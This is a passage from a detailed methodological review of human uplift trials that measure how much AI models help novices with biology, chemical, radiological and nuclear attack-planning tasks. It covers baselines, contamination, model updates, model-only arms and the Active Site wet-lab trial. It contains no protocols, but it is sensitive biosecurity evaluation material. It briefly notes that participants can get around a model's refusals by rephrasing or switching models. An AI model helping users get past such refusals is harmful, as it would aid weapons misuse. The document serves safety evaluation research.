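The marginal argument also depends on the rival model remaining available. It is strongest when the rival model is open-weight, because nobody can recall it. A company that hosts its model can add safeguards later, and a developer that has relaxed its own in the meantime will have made the problem worse. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits a race to the bottom, but the least careful company still determines how far the others may relax their safeguards. The condition about overall risk gives less protection than it seems to, because adjustments that each look negligible could add up.

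Marginal uplift is the right figure for predicting what one release will change. It can't be the only test, because an unlimited series of releases could each add little and pass. A developer that relies on marginal uplift being small also has to show that it is. In the three-group example, the 5-point difference between the new model and its rival has a 95% interval of roughly −9 to 19 points, so the new model's true advantage over the rival might be almost as large as its measured advantage over search. Showing that the advantage over the rival is small takes an equivalence test and far more participants.

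### Contamination and spillover

People in the control arm can benefit from the model through *spillover* as well as contamination. For example, a participant with the model might find a good approach and mention it to a colleague without it. Paskov and colleagues think spillover is most likely where people already work together, as in classrooms and laboratories. One interviewee expected cheating to be a particular problem with an internet-only control arm.

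Both problems usually shrink the measured uplift. If a share *c* of the control arm uses the model and gains as much from it as the treatment arm does, then

measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift

For a true rise from 30% to 50%, the effect is as follows:

| Control arm using the model | Control arm's success rate | Measured uplift | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20 points | 90 |
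| 10% | 32% | 18 points | 113 |
| 25% | 35% | 15 points | 166 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 384 |

Adding participants restores the power to detect an effect, but it doesn't correct the estimate of the effect's size. This error is most dangerous when a developer wants to show that uplift is small. Suppose the margin is 10 points, the true uplift is 12 and a quarter of the control arm uses the model. The expected result is 9 points, and a large enough trial will clear a model that should have failed.

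The interviewees suggested several remedies, which Paskov and colleagues present as possibilities, not tested methods. Researchers can lend participants restricted Chromebooks or block AI sites on the network, though neither stops someone from using a phone. They can recruit from scattered places or schedule the two arms at different times, so that participants don't meet. Several interviewees stressed incentives to follow the rules, because monitoring alone isn't enough. Bonuses for finishing the task are risky because they reward cheating in the control arm. Participants in that arm have less reason to cheat if they are given a good rival model.

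When people can't avoid talking to each other, researchers can assign whole groups to one arm. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to how participants influence one another. This requires a larger trial because members of a group tend to resemble each other. With 20 laboratories of 10 people and a correlation of 0.05 within each laboratory, 200 participants provide about as much information as 138 independent ones.

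Monitoring and amnesties deal with the cheating that still happens. An amnesty lets participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they used a model, so researchers can exclude their data. But excluding it can introduce a new bias, because participants who cheat may differ from the rest.

Suppose 20 of the 100 people in the control arm secretly use the model, and these 20 are more resourceful than the rest. Without the model, 10 of them would have finished, along with 20 of the other 80. With it, 14 of them finish, so the control arm's total is 34 instead of 30, and the measured uplift is 16 points, below the true uplift of 20 points over a control arm with no AI. If the researchers remove the 20 cheats, 20 of the remaining 80 people have finished, or 25%, and the measured uplift rises to 25 points, which is too high.

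The main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned arm, with the exclusion result reported beside it. If the researchers know how many people cheated, they can also correct the estimate. Dividing the measured 16 points by 0.8, the share of the control arm that didn't cheat, recovers the true 20 points, as long as the cheats gained as much as everyone else and the whole treatment arm used the model. An amnesty will probably miss some cheats. If only 10 of the 20 confess, the corrected figure is 16/0.9, or about 18 points, which is still too low.

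Longer and more realistic studies give participants more chances to cheat and to talk to each other. A supervised afternoon session in a computer room avoids most of this, but it may reveal little about a project that takes months.

### Models that change during the trial

Paskov and colleagues list nine problems with uplift studies, and they class only one as specific to language models: the treatment can change during the study without anyone telling the researchers. An AI company may update the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or its tools. One interviewee had planned a cybersecurity study around public models that could run code and install software. The same model later began to refuse more often, and the team could no longer access the earlier version.

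How an update distorts the result depends on who receives it. If the model changes for everyone at once, the comparison between the arms can remain fair, but it no longer estimates the effect of a single model. Suppose the first version raises success from 30% to 50%, and an update then adds refusals, so that the second version raises it only to 40%. If half of the participants in each arm take part before the update and half after, the treatment arm averages 45%. The measured uplift is then 15 points, although the first version's uplift is 20 points and the second's is 10. If the developer later removed the added refusals, the estimate would be 5 points too low.

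If some people in the treatment arm receive the update while others working at the same time do not, the arm contains two different treatments, and averaging over them may hide the effect of the version that matters most. Scheduling the whole control arm for January and the whole treatment arm for March prevents the two arms from mixing, but any change in the search engine or the news between those months then looks like an effect of the model. Running the arms in separate weeks, in random order, keeps them apart without tying either to one season.

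The remedy is a *pinned version*, a copy of the model that the provider agrees not to change until the study ends. Interviewees wanted providers to guarantee this and to label both the model and its configuration, because a new filter can matter as much as a new model. For sensitive systems, researchers could use the fixed copy inside a secure environment without a public release. Without the provider's cooperation, a team can still record the date and version of every session and send the model the same harmless test questions each morning, so that it at least notices many of the changes. It should do the same for any model in the control arm, including the one that writes the search summaries.

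### Choosing and reporting more than one baseline

The interviewees in Paskov and colleagues' study wanted researchers to state which existing tool or way of working the model displaces, and to agree on standard sets of tools for common settings. Until such standards exist, a team can proceed as follows:

1. Ask whoever will use the result which decision it is for, and choose the main control arm to match. For a release decision, that is normally the best public model. For OpenAI's High level in biology, it is the closest practical approximation to 2021 tools.
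2. Add a control arm that can stay the same from one trial to the next, such as search with chatbots blocked and AI summaries turned off. If money allows only one control arm, this is usually the safer choice for a decision about safeguards, because it keeps the accumulated change in view.
3. Write down every tool in each arm, with versions, dates, paid subscriptions, refusal settings and hours of expert help. Give capable operators their normal working tools in all arms.
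4. Calculate the sample size separately for each comparison. In the three-group example, 90 people per arm are enough to detect the 20-point difference from search, but detecting the 5-point difference from the rival takes about 1,560. A team that can't recruit that many should give the interval and not claim that the new model adds nothing.
5. Decide before the trial how to handle contamination and model updates. Afterwards, report how many people in the control arm used a model and what changed during the study.
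6. Publish the success rate in every arm as well as the differences, so that readers can make their own comparisons.

A study might report that within a week, 50% of operators finished the task with the new model, 45% with the best model public on 1 March 2026, and 30% with internet search and no AI. A later team can repeat the search arm with similar operators and the same task. If 38% now finish with search alone, the operators or the web have probably changed, and the team shouldn't compare its new model's success rate with the old 30%.

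## Adding arms for the model alone and for revised work

A two-arm trial can show that people do better with the model, but not whether they contributed anything themselves. The 50 successful operators in the running example might have corrected the model's mistakes, or they might have pasted in the task and handed in the reply, in which case their own skill hardly mattered.

Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend at least three conditions: the usual control arm (people alone), the usual treatment arm (people with the model, through the interface real users would have), and a *model-only arm*, in which the model does the same tasks by itself.

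### Two ratios

Vaccaro and colleagues define two ratios from these conditions:

U = result with both / result of the human alone

S = result with both / the better of the human alone and the model alone

U is the uplift ratio used in the earlier examples. S measures *synergy*, and a value above 1 means that people with the model do better than both people alone and the model alone.

Suppose researchers run the trial on three tasks and add 100 runs of the model alone for each. The people happen to get the same results on all three tasks:

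| Task | Human alone | Model alone | Both | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 50% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| B | 30% | 50% | 50% | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| C | 30% | 70% | 50% | 1.67 | 0.71 |

On task A, the model rarely succeeds alone, so people must be doing something useful with its help. On task C, people would have done better to submit the model's work unchanged. The result on task B is ambiguous because people may have passed on the model's answers, or they may have fixed ten failed attempts and spoiled ten good ones. Researchers who keep the session logs can tell which happened by grading the model's first reply in each session and comparing it with what the participant submitted.

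A safety decision should rest on U and the model's own success rate. S helps indicate whether uplift could grow once people use the model better, but it doesn't measure danger. It is lowest on task C, where the model is most capable and an operator who learned to trust it could reach 70% success, for an uplift ratio of 2.33. On task A, trusting the model would lower the operator's success rate to 10%.

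S is also useful when nobody succeeds without the model, which makes U infinite. If the model alone succeeds 20% of the time and novices using it succeed 15% of the time, S is 0.75. The novices can now do something they couldn't do before, but their involvement doesn't improve on what the model achieves alone.

A high S can come from choosing well between people's answers and the model's, so it doesn't prove that they improved each other's work. Suppose people alone answer 30 of 100 questions correctly and the model alone answers 40, with 12 in common. Someone who always kept whichever answer was right would score 58, and S would be 1.45. That takes good judgement, but it differs from *interaction*, in which the two produce an answer that neither had.

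The ratio is also biased slightly downward, because its denominator is the higher of two estimates. If all three conditions have a true success rate of 40% and 100 attempts each, the higher of the two solo results will average about 43%, and S will be about 0.94 instead of 1. More runs of the model reduce the bias and cost little. Detecting a difference between 40% for the model alone and 50% for a person and the model together takes about 385 attempts in each condition at 80% power. If thousands of runs have already established the model's solo rate almost exactly, about 200 people working with the model are enough.

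### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran all three conditions on eight sets of biology problems and compared some of the results with experts' scores. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, answered questions from six of the sets over two months, switching between working with and without models from task to task. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers gave them longer coding tasks and randomly assigned each of them to one condition.

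People in the control condition could search the web, with Google's AI summaries turned off. Those in the treatment condition could consult several models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The time limit was 90 minutes for most of the multiple-choice questions and 13 hours for the longest task.

The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this appears to be an odds ratio. The paper labels the interval that way, and its adjusted figures show accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%, close to the 18% that an odds ratio of 4.16 would give. Novices with models therefore gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers as those without.

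Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% against 5.1% on a test of virology troubleshooting, and 41.3% against 10.4% on a test about human pathogens. The virology gain is larger as a ratio (5.4 against 4.0) but smaller in percentage points (23 against 31). The exception was the 13-hour virology task, on which novices averaged 53% with models and 58% without. All participants had received the key published paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the searching a model would have helped with.

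Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them:

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.70 |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.32 |

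For the first three tests, the last column equals S because novices without models scored below the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, S is between 1 and 1.32, depending on how well the novices scored without models.

That last result is the only clear sign of synergy in the table, but the evidence is weak. It comes from 18 questions, each answered by one participant. Some participants had found the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. The novices also had up to four hours and access to the web, whereas the models answered from a single prompt. The gain could have come from extra time and information as easily as from human judgement.

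The shortfalls on molecular biology and LAB-Bench are larger, but how people used the answers may not explain all of them. Novices spread their questions over many models, and only about a third of the messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model-only figure is for the strongest model, some of the gap reflects which model people chose to ask. These results also depend on only ten people, however many questions they answered.

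Most participants did more than pass on the first reply. About 81% asked a model directly for answers to key questions, but 83% also tried to verify what it told them. Participants recorded their best guess every half hour, and on most tests the scores of those with models rose over time, while the scores of those without hardly changed. Yet participants who deferred more to the models tended to perform better, which suggests that some of the checking replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Participants with models who reported complete confidence were right only about 45% of the time, so they were poor judges of which answers to keep.

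Researchers found similar behaviour in ordinary work before anyone looked for it in misuse trials. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 systematic review and meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, as evidence that novices may rely too little on a model even when it outperforms them. That literature mainly covers harmless tasks such as clinical decisions and writing, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that its findings don't readily apply to misuse. It usually reports results for the average user, while a safety study may need to measure what a determined user can do.

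On molecular biology questions, a novice who submitted the strongest model's answers unchanged would have scored nearly twice as high as the novices in the study did. If the novices scored lower because of how they used the model, measured uplift could rise without any change in the model, as users learned when to keep its answers unchanged.

### Specifying the model-only arm

The model's own score depends on what it receives, which tools it has and how the researchers count refusals. In the 13-hour virology task in Zhang and colleagues' study, these differed so much from the human conditions that an S calculated from the results would mean very little. Participants got the key paper, while the models had to find relevant literature. The instructions for participants accidentally left out a required part of the last subtask, so graders marked people on seven criteria and the models on ten.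 Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero.

Refusals alone can reverse the conclusion. Suppose people score 20% alone and 50% with models, while two models score 60% alone and two others refuse every question. If refusals count as failures, the models average 30% and S is 1.67. If refusals are excluded, the average is 60% and S is 0.83. The problem is common in biology. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology troubleshooting test, compared scores corrected for refusals when it evaluated a pre-release model, because Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related tests.

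Which score to use depends on what the arm is for. Counting refusals as failures measures how an unmodified product responds to a single request. It is poor evidence of whether people relayed the model's answers, because they can rephrase a refused request or try another model. About 90% of the participants with models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. Researchers should report both scores, or use a version of the model that doesn't refuse in both the model-only and the treatment arm.

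Researchers also need to choose the model in advance. If they test ten models and put the highest score in the denominator, they compare people who had to guess which model to trust with a model chosen after the scores were known. They can avoid this by choosing the model based on a separate set of questions. Writing a long, expert prompt for the model-only arm also adds human expertise to a condition that is supposed to contain none. A fair default is to give the model the same instructions, documents, web access and output format as the participants.

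### A misleading comparison in the press

The Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts three results from the virology troubleshooting test side by side. Experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%. If we treat them as one experiment, these figures suggest that people get only about half of a model's capability when they use it.

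The first two figures match the 22.2% and 27.7% that Zhang and colleagues report. The third does not appear in the text of their paper, and the article gives no source for it. The third figure is also for "the latest models", whereas the novices used models from the first half of 2025. Dividing 28% by 55–61% gives about 0.5, but this isn't S, because part of the gap comes from progress between generations of models.

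Even the comparison between experts and novices is loose. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90. The novice study used 60 of these questions, with two participants answering each. If half of those answers came from people with models, the novices' 27.7% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the experts' 22.2% is well within range. The figures support the claim that novices with models can score roughly as well as experts on this test when they have more time, but they don't show that the novices were better.

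SecureBio's results also support the broader claim that models alone now beat experts on such tests. When it introduced its public dashboard, SecureBio reported that frontier models had surpassed human-expert baselines. Its model scores are comparable with one another because it runs every model through the same pipeline with identical settings. To learn how much people add to or subtract from a model's score, researchers would have to give novices the same model versions and questions used in the model-only arm.

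### Plans made from scratch and plans revised with the model

An operator may bring a model in at the start of a project or turn to it when a plan already exists. The trial at Amazon by Gupta and colleagues, whose recruitment and proxy tasks came up earlier, separated the two. For each of four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), it divided participants among three groups:

| Group | Day 1, six hours | Day 2, four hours |
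|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Writes a plan with a search engine | Revises the plan with the model |
| Control only | Writes a plan with a search engine | Does not take part |
| Treatment only | Writes a plan with the model | Does not take part |

*Generative uplift* is the model's effect on a plan made from scratch. The researchers estimated it by comparing the treatment-only group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups combined. *Revisionist uplift* is the model's effect on an existing plan. They estimated it from the change between the crossover group's two versions.

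The study reports 527 participants, which it also calls "red teams", but the group sizes it lists add up to 531. It is presented as a randomised trial, but its account of the assignment mentions only an attempt to balance the groups by earlier experience with language models. It is also unclear whether people with the model could use a search engine. If they couldn't, the trial measured the effect of replacing search with the model, which may be smaller than the effect of adding the model to search.

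Two technical experts and two specialists in the operations of violent groups scored every plan blind. Another expert joined if two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale or 30 points on a percentage scale. Before grading, facilitators removed remarks such as "the LLM told me". Participants had to write in the same first-person style, which made it harder to recognise the model's prose.

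Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in the radiological domain but not in the biological, nuclear or chemical domains. Radiological plans made from scratch with the model were significantly better on technical measures. In the chemical domain, revising plans with the model improved some operational scores but not technical quality. Amazon then added training data and filters aimed at the weaknesses the trial had found, and the model was below the study's thresholds when retested.

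Good instruction was not enough to produce uplift. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological domain showed material uplift. Grading the model's answers without a control group would have made the two domains look equally worrying.

### Requiring both comparisons to pass

Under Amazon's rule, a domain shows material uplift if at least one measure passes in both comparisons, from scratch and in revision. To pass, the difference must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the scale's range (1 point on an 11-point scale or 10 points on a percentage scale).

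The tests compare ranks instead of averages. For plans made from scratch, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test ranks the scores from all the groups together and checks whether the treatment-only group's scores tend to rank higher. For revised plans, the signed-rank test ranks the participants' changes by size and checks whether the improvements outweigh the declines.

Gupta and colleagues adopted the double requirement to be more confident that any uplift they reported was real and not noise. It makes false alarms rare. For a single measure and two independent tests at the 5% level, a useless model would appear to improve both results less than 0.1% of the time, whereas it would appear to improve at least one about 5% of the time.

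Requiring a model to pass both comparisons raises the chance of missing a real effect. If each comparison has 80% power and they are independent, a model that helps in both ways will pass both only 64% of the time. The actual figure may be somewhat higher because the two comparisons share the crossover group's first-day plans. The groups were also small. Comparing 45 people with 90 gives 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations on a single measure. With a correction for 20 measures, the difference must be about 0.7 standard deviations to be detected with the same power.

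The main objection is that the two comparisons estimate different things, which a larger trial wouldn't change. Suppose plans average 4 points without a model, 6 when people start with the model, and 4.5 when they use it for revision. Under the rule, this counts as no material uplift because the half-point gain from revision is too small, even though an attacker who starts with the model gains 2 points. Gupta and colleagues found at least one domain in which the two effects were significant and went in opposite directions. Attackers can choose whichever way of working suits them, so a lack of uplift in one comparison shouldn't cancel uplift in the other.

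For a decision about safeguards, either kind of uplift should be enough to trigger mitigation or a follow-up trial. Requiring both makes more sense for a broad claim that the model helps at whatever stage people use it. In both cases, evaluators should report the two results separately.

### The missing arm

The crossover group had ten hours and used the model only in the last four. No group came back on the second day to revise its plan with a search engine alone. The change in scores therefore combines the model's effect with four more hours of work, practice at the task and a fresh look at the first draft.

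Imagine that the researchers had included such a group, and that the average scores on a scale of 0 to 10 were as follows:

| Second-day condition | Day 1 | Day 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revises with the model | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Revises with search alone | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Amazon's method would give a revisionist uplift of 1.5 points, above the 1-point minimum. But the model's effect is the difference between the two changes, which is 0.5 points and would be below the minimum.

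How much people improve with more time alone is hard to guess. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the scores of novices without models stayed largely flat as the hours passed. But the questions mostly had fixed answers, and a novice who can't find an answer in one hour may not find it in three. A written plan has many parts, and the graders rewarded completeness, so another four hours could easily help.

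The ratings in Gupta and colleagues' study offer a hint. Experts estimated each plan's chance of achieving delivery, ignoring the consequences. These are the averages for the two kinds of plan made with the model:

| Domain | Technical experts: from scratch | Technical experts: revised | Operational experts: from scratch | Operational experts: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 12% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
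| Biological | 7% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 28% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

Operational experts preferred the revised plans in three domains, by 7 to 11 points. Technical experts saw almost no difference, except in the radiological domain, where they preferred the plans made from scratch. One explanation is that extra time helps people think through practical arrangements but doesn't supply missing science. Another is that a model is especially useful for improving the operational side of an existing plan. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the revised plans differed from the plans made from scratch in both total time and when the model was introduced.

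The chemical result is the most vulnerable to this problem, because its main sign of uplift was in the operational scores of revised plans. The radiological finding is safer, because it includes an advantage in plans made from scratch, and everyone making those plans had the same six hours. Its "material" label is less secure, because the rule also required a pass in revision. In the domains without material uplift, extra time is unlikely to have hidden an effect, because it would normally raise revision scores. Fatigue on the second day could have lowered them.

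Amazon could have filled the gap without recruiting anyone new by inviting the control-only group back for four hours with a search engine. That would have added 178 plans across the four domains and about 700 to 1,070 expert gradings. Estimating the difference between two changes also takes more people than estimating one change. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 1-point effect at 80% power takes about 63 people in each group. With 45 in each, the power is about 66%.

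Participants should learn their second-day condition only when that day begins. People who know they will get a model may leave the hard parts of the plan for later, which lowers their first score and inflates the apparent improvement. If the researchers also want to know whether it is better to start with the model or add it later, the treatment-only group has to return too, so everyone has ten hours.

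The trial had no model-only arm either, so it can't show what participants contributed. Researchers could add two, under the same security as the rest of the trial. In one, the model would write plans from scratch. In the other, it would revise copies of the crossover group's first drafts after a single standard instruction. If its revisions scored as well as those participants made with its help, the participants' second day of work added little, at least to the average score. These arms need no participants, though experts still have to grade the plans. If a team can make only one addition and wants to make a claim about revision, it should bring back the control group first, because without that group it won't know whether the model improved the plans at all.

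## Trials with novices and what a null result shows

On computer-based biology questions, novices with models gave about three and a half times as many correct answers as novices without them, but the largest laboratory trial so far found no comparable gain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the novices with models completed the main set of tasks, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone. Researchers call this a *null* result, meaning that the data give no good reason to reject the idea that the treatment has no effect. The result is only partly reassuring, because a trial with nine successes in total could have revealed only large effects.

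### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and about four in five were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the model arm and 76 to the control arm. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers gave them safety training and told them what to achieve, but not how or with which materials.

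The trial used five tasks to represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The virus was harmless. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production) as the primary outcome.

People in the control arm could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but they couldn't post questions. The researchers blocked AI tools, including search summaries, on the network and on the Chromebooks they lent out. The model arm had the same resources plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone took a four-hour course in using models before the assignment, so unequal training could not explain a difference in results.

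Four people in the control arm later admitted to using AI occasionally, but this contamination was slight, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The researchers changed the treatment during the trial by adding GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out in August. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which arm each sample came from. The main analysis included the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions.

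Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

### What four successes against five exclude

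The estimated uplift on the primary outcome is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to 6 points. A method better suited to small counts gives −10 to 7. The data are therefore compatible with a true success rate that nearly doubled, from 6.6% to about 13%. The ratio is even less certain. Hong and colleagues estimate it at 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial's P value of 0.76 is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they have no effect, not the chance that they don't help. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants can substantially change a result based on so few successes. If six people in the model arm had succeeded instead of four, the ratio would have been 1.18.

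The trial was so uninformative about the primary outcome because the planners had expected many more successes. They based the sample size on simulated success rates, and two of the three core tasks turned out to be far harder:

| Task | Internet only: assumed | Internet only: observed | With models: assumed | With models: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
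| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

At the assumed rates, 75 people per arm would have given 90% power in a one-sided test. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control arm's actual rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. By the formula given earlier, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% takes about 320 people per arm.

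The planners were not alone in their optimism. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts. The differences and ratios below are between those medians:

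| | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the models were less useful than the forecasters expected. The trial supports this well in percentage points, since even the superforecasters' 8 points lies outside the interval for the difference. But every ratio in the table lies inside the interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but they may have been right about how much a model multiplies a novice's chances.

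Comparing the hypothesis that the models have no effect with the hypothesis that they double the success rate leads to the same conclusion. When each hypothesis uses the baseline that fits the data best, the observed counts are only about 2.6 times as likely under no effect as under a doubling. Someone who considered only these two hypotheses, and thought them equally likely before the trial, should still give the doubling a chance of about 28% afterwards.

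Active Site says the data give "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair if "large" means 10 percentage points or more. The trial would pass the equivalence test described earlier with that margin, but anyone choosing the margin now would already know the result. A model could also make novices two and a half times as likely to succeed and still fall within it.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking two questions from scientific journal clubs when reading AI safety evaluations: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Hong and colleagues measured the effect of access to mid-2025 models on paid novices who had 156 hours and a stocked laboratory and were not allowed to study at home. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues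 warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

### Signs of help with individual tasks

The clearest sign of uplift is in cell culture, where 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The difference is about 14 points (95% interval −2 to 29, one-sided P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues write that access to models improved performance on this task, which is a little strong for a result that missed their own threshold and was one of four secondary outcomes, none of them corrected for multiple testing. But people with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, which makes a real effect more plausible.

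The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The model arm had a higher completion rate than the other arm on 21 of the 22 steps in the paper's count, or 16 of 17 in Active Site's summary. These comparisons aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A few persistent people in one arm can therefore raise its completion rate on several steps. A better analysis uses the furthest step each person reached in each task. By that measure, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

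After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are similar to some degree, so the many successes in cell culture help to estimate the effect on tasks where few people succeeded. They estimated that AI models raised success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true factor is above 1.

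The upper limit of 2.62 applies to a single task, so the effect of models on a whole project could be larger. (The primary outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence.) If a model made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. For the core tasks together, the Bayesian model gives a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This interval is narrower than the raw one because of the assumption that the tasks respond alike. Cloning gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since it was the only task on which the model arm did worse.

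Modest help with individual tasks is therefore more likely than not. Whether it adds up to more completed projects remains unknown.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Commentators have explained the null result in two ways. Novices may have failed because laboratory work takes practice at handling and observing materials, in which case improving the written advice may change little. Or the advice may have been wrong, and a newer, more accurate model could then change the result a lot.

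Some of the trial's findings suggest that *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to put into words, mattered. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models lost some confidence in them, while those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

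Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In the control arm, more than half of the unsupervised novices succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks without a model, which supports their view. The low success rates in cloning and virus production could come from a lack of either kind of skill.

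Researchers at SecureBio and RAND looked for the cause in the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) focused on a part of the cloning task that requires no manual skill. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

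According to the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the model arm requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded (21%), so nearly four in five appeared to have failed at the bench work. But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what each person had actually used in the last attempt, and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials and 4 more the wrong method. Only 29 had started the bench work with a choice that could succeed. The 12 successes are 41% of that group, about twice the rate under the original coding.

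The transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

With correct advice, the 31 people who chose wrongly might have chosen well. If they had then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who make good choices on the computer may also be more careful at the bench. Virus production would still have limited completion of all three core tasks, since about 14 people in the model arm succeeded at it. Even if everyone had completed the cloning task, the primary outcome could have risen from 5.2% to 18% at most.

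Wrong advice is a convincing explanation for many of the model arm's failures. To explain why the two arms did equally well, we would also need to know how many people in the control arm started the bench work with a workable choice. If the control arm made as many wrong choices as the model arm, the models failed to help with the decision, but if it made fewer, the models made people's choices worse. Hong and colleagues found that both arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the measure that Rodriguez and colleagues later found too generous.

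Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. Their evidence makes this plausible but cannot show how much more, because it concerns the models' answers, and the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often scored well below the models they were using. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

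### Comparing only those who reach a later step

The difference between the 41% and the same figure for the control arm would not be a sound measure of the model's effect on bench work, even with perfect notebooks. Random assignment made the arms alike at the start, but the model can influence who reaches the later step, so the people who get there may differ between arms.

Suppose each arm has 100 people, of whom 50 are good with their hands and 50 are clumsy. At the bench, 60% of the skilled people succeed and 20% of the clumsy ones, with or without the model. The model helps only with the planning that comes before, and only the clumsy people need that help:

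| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people who reach the bench | 40 | 40 |
| Clumsy people who reach the bench | 10 | 40 |
| Successes at the bench | 24 + 2 = 26 | 24 + 8 = 32 |
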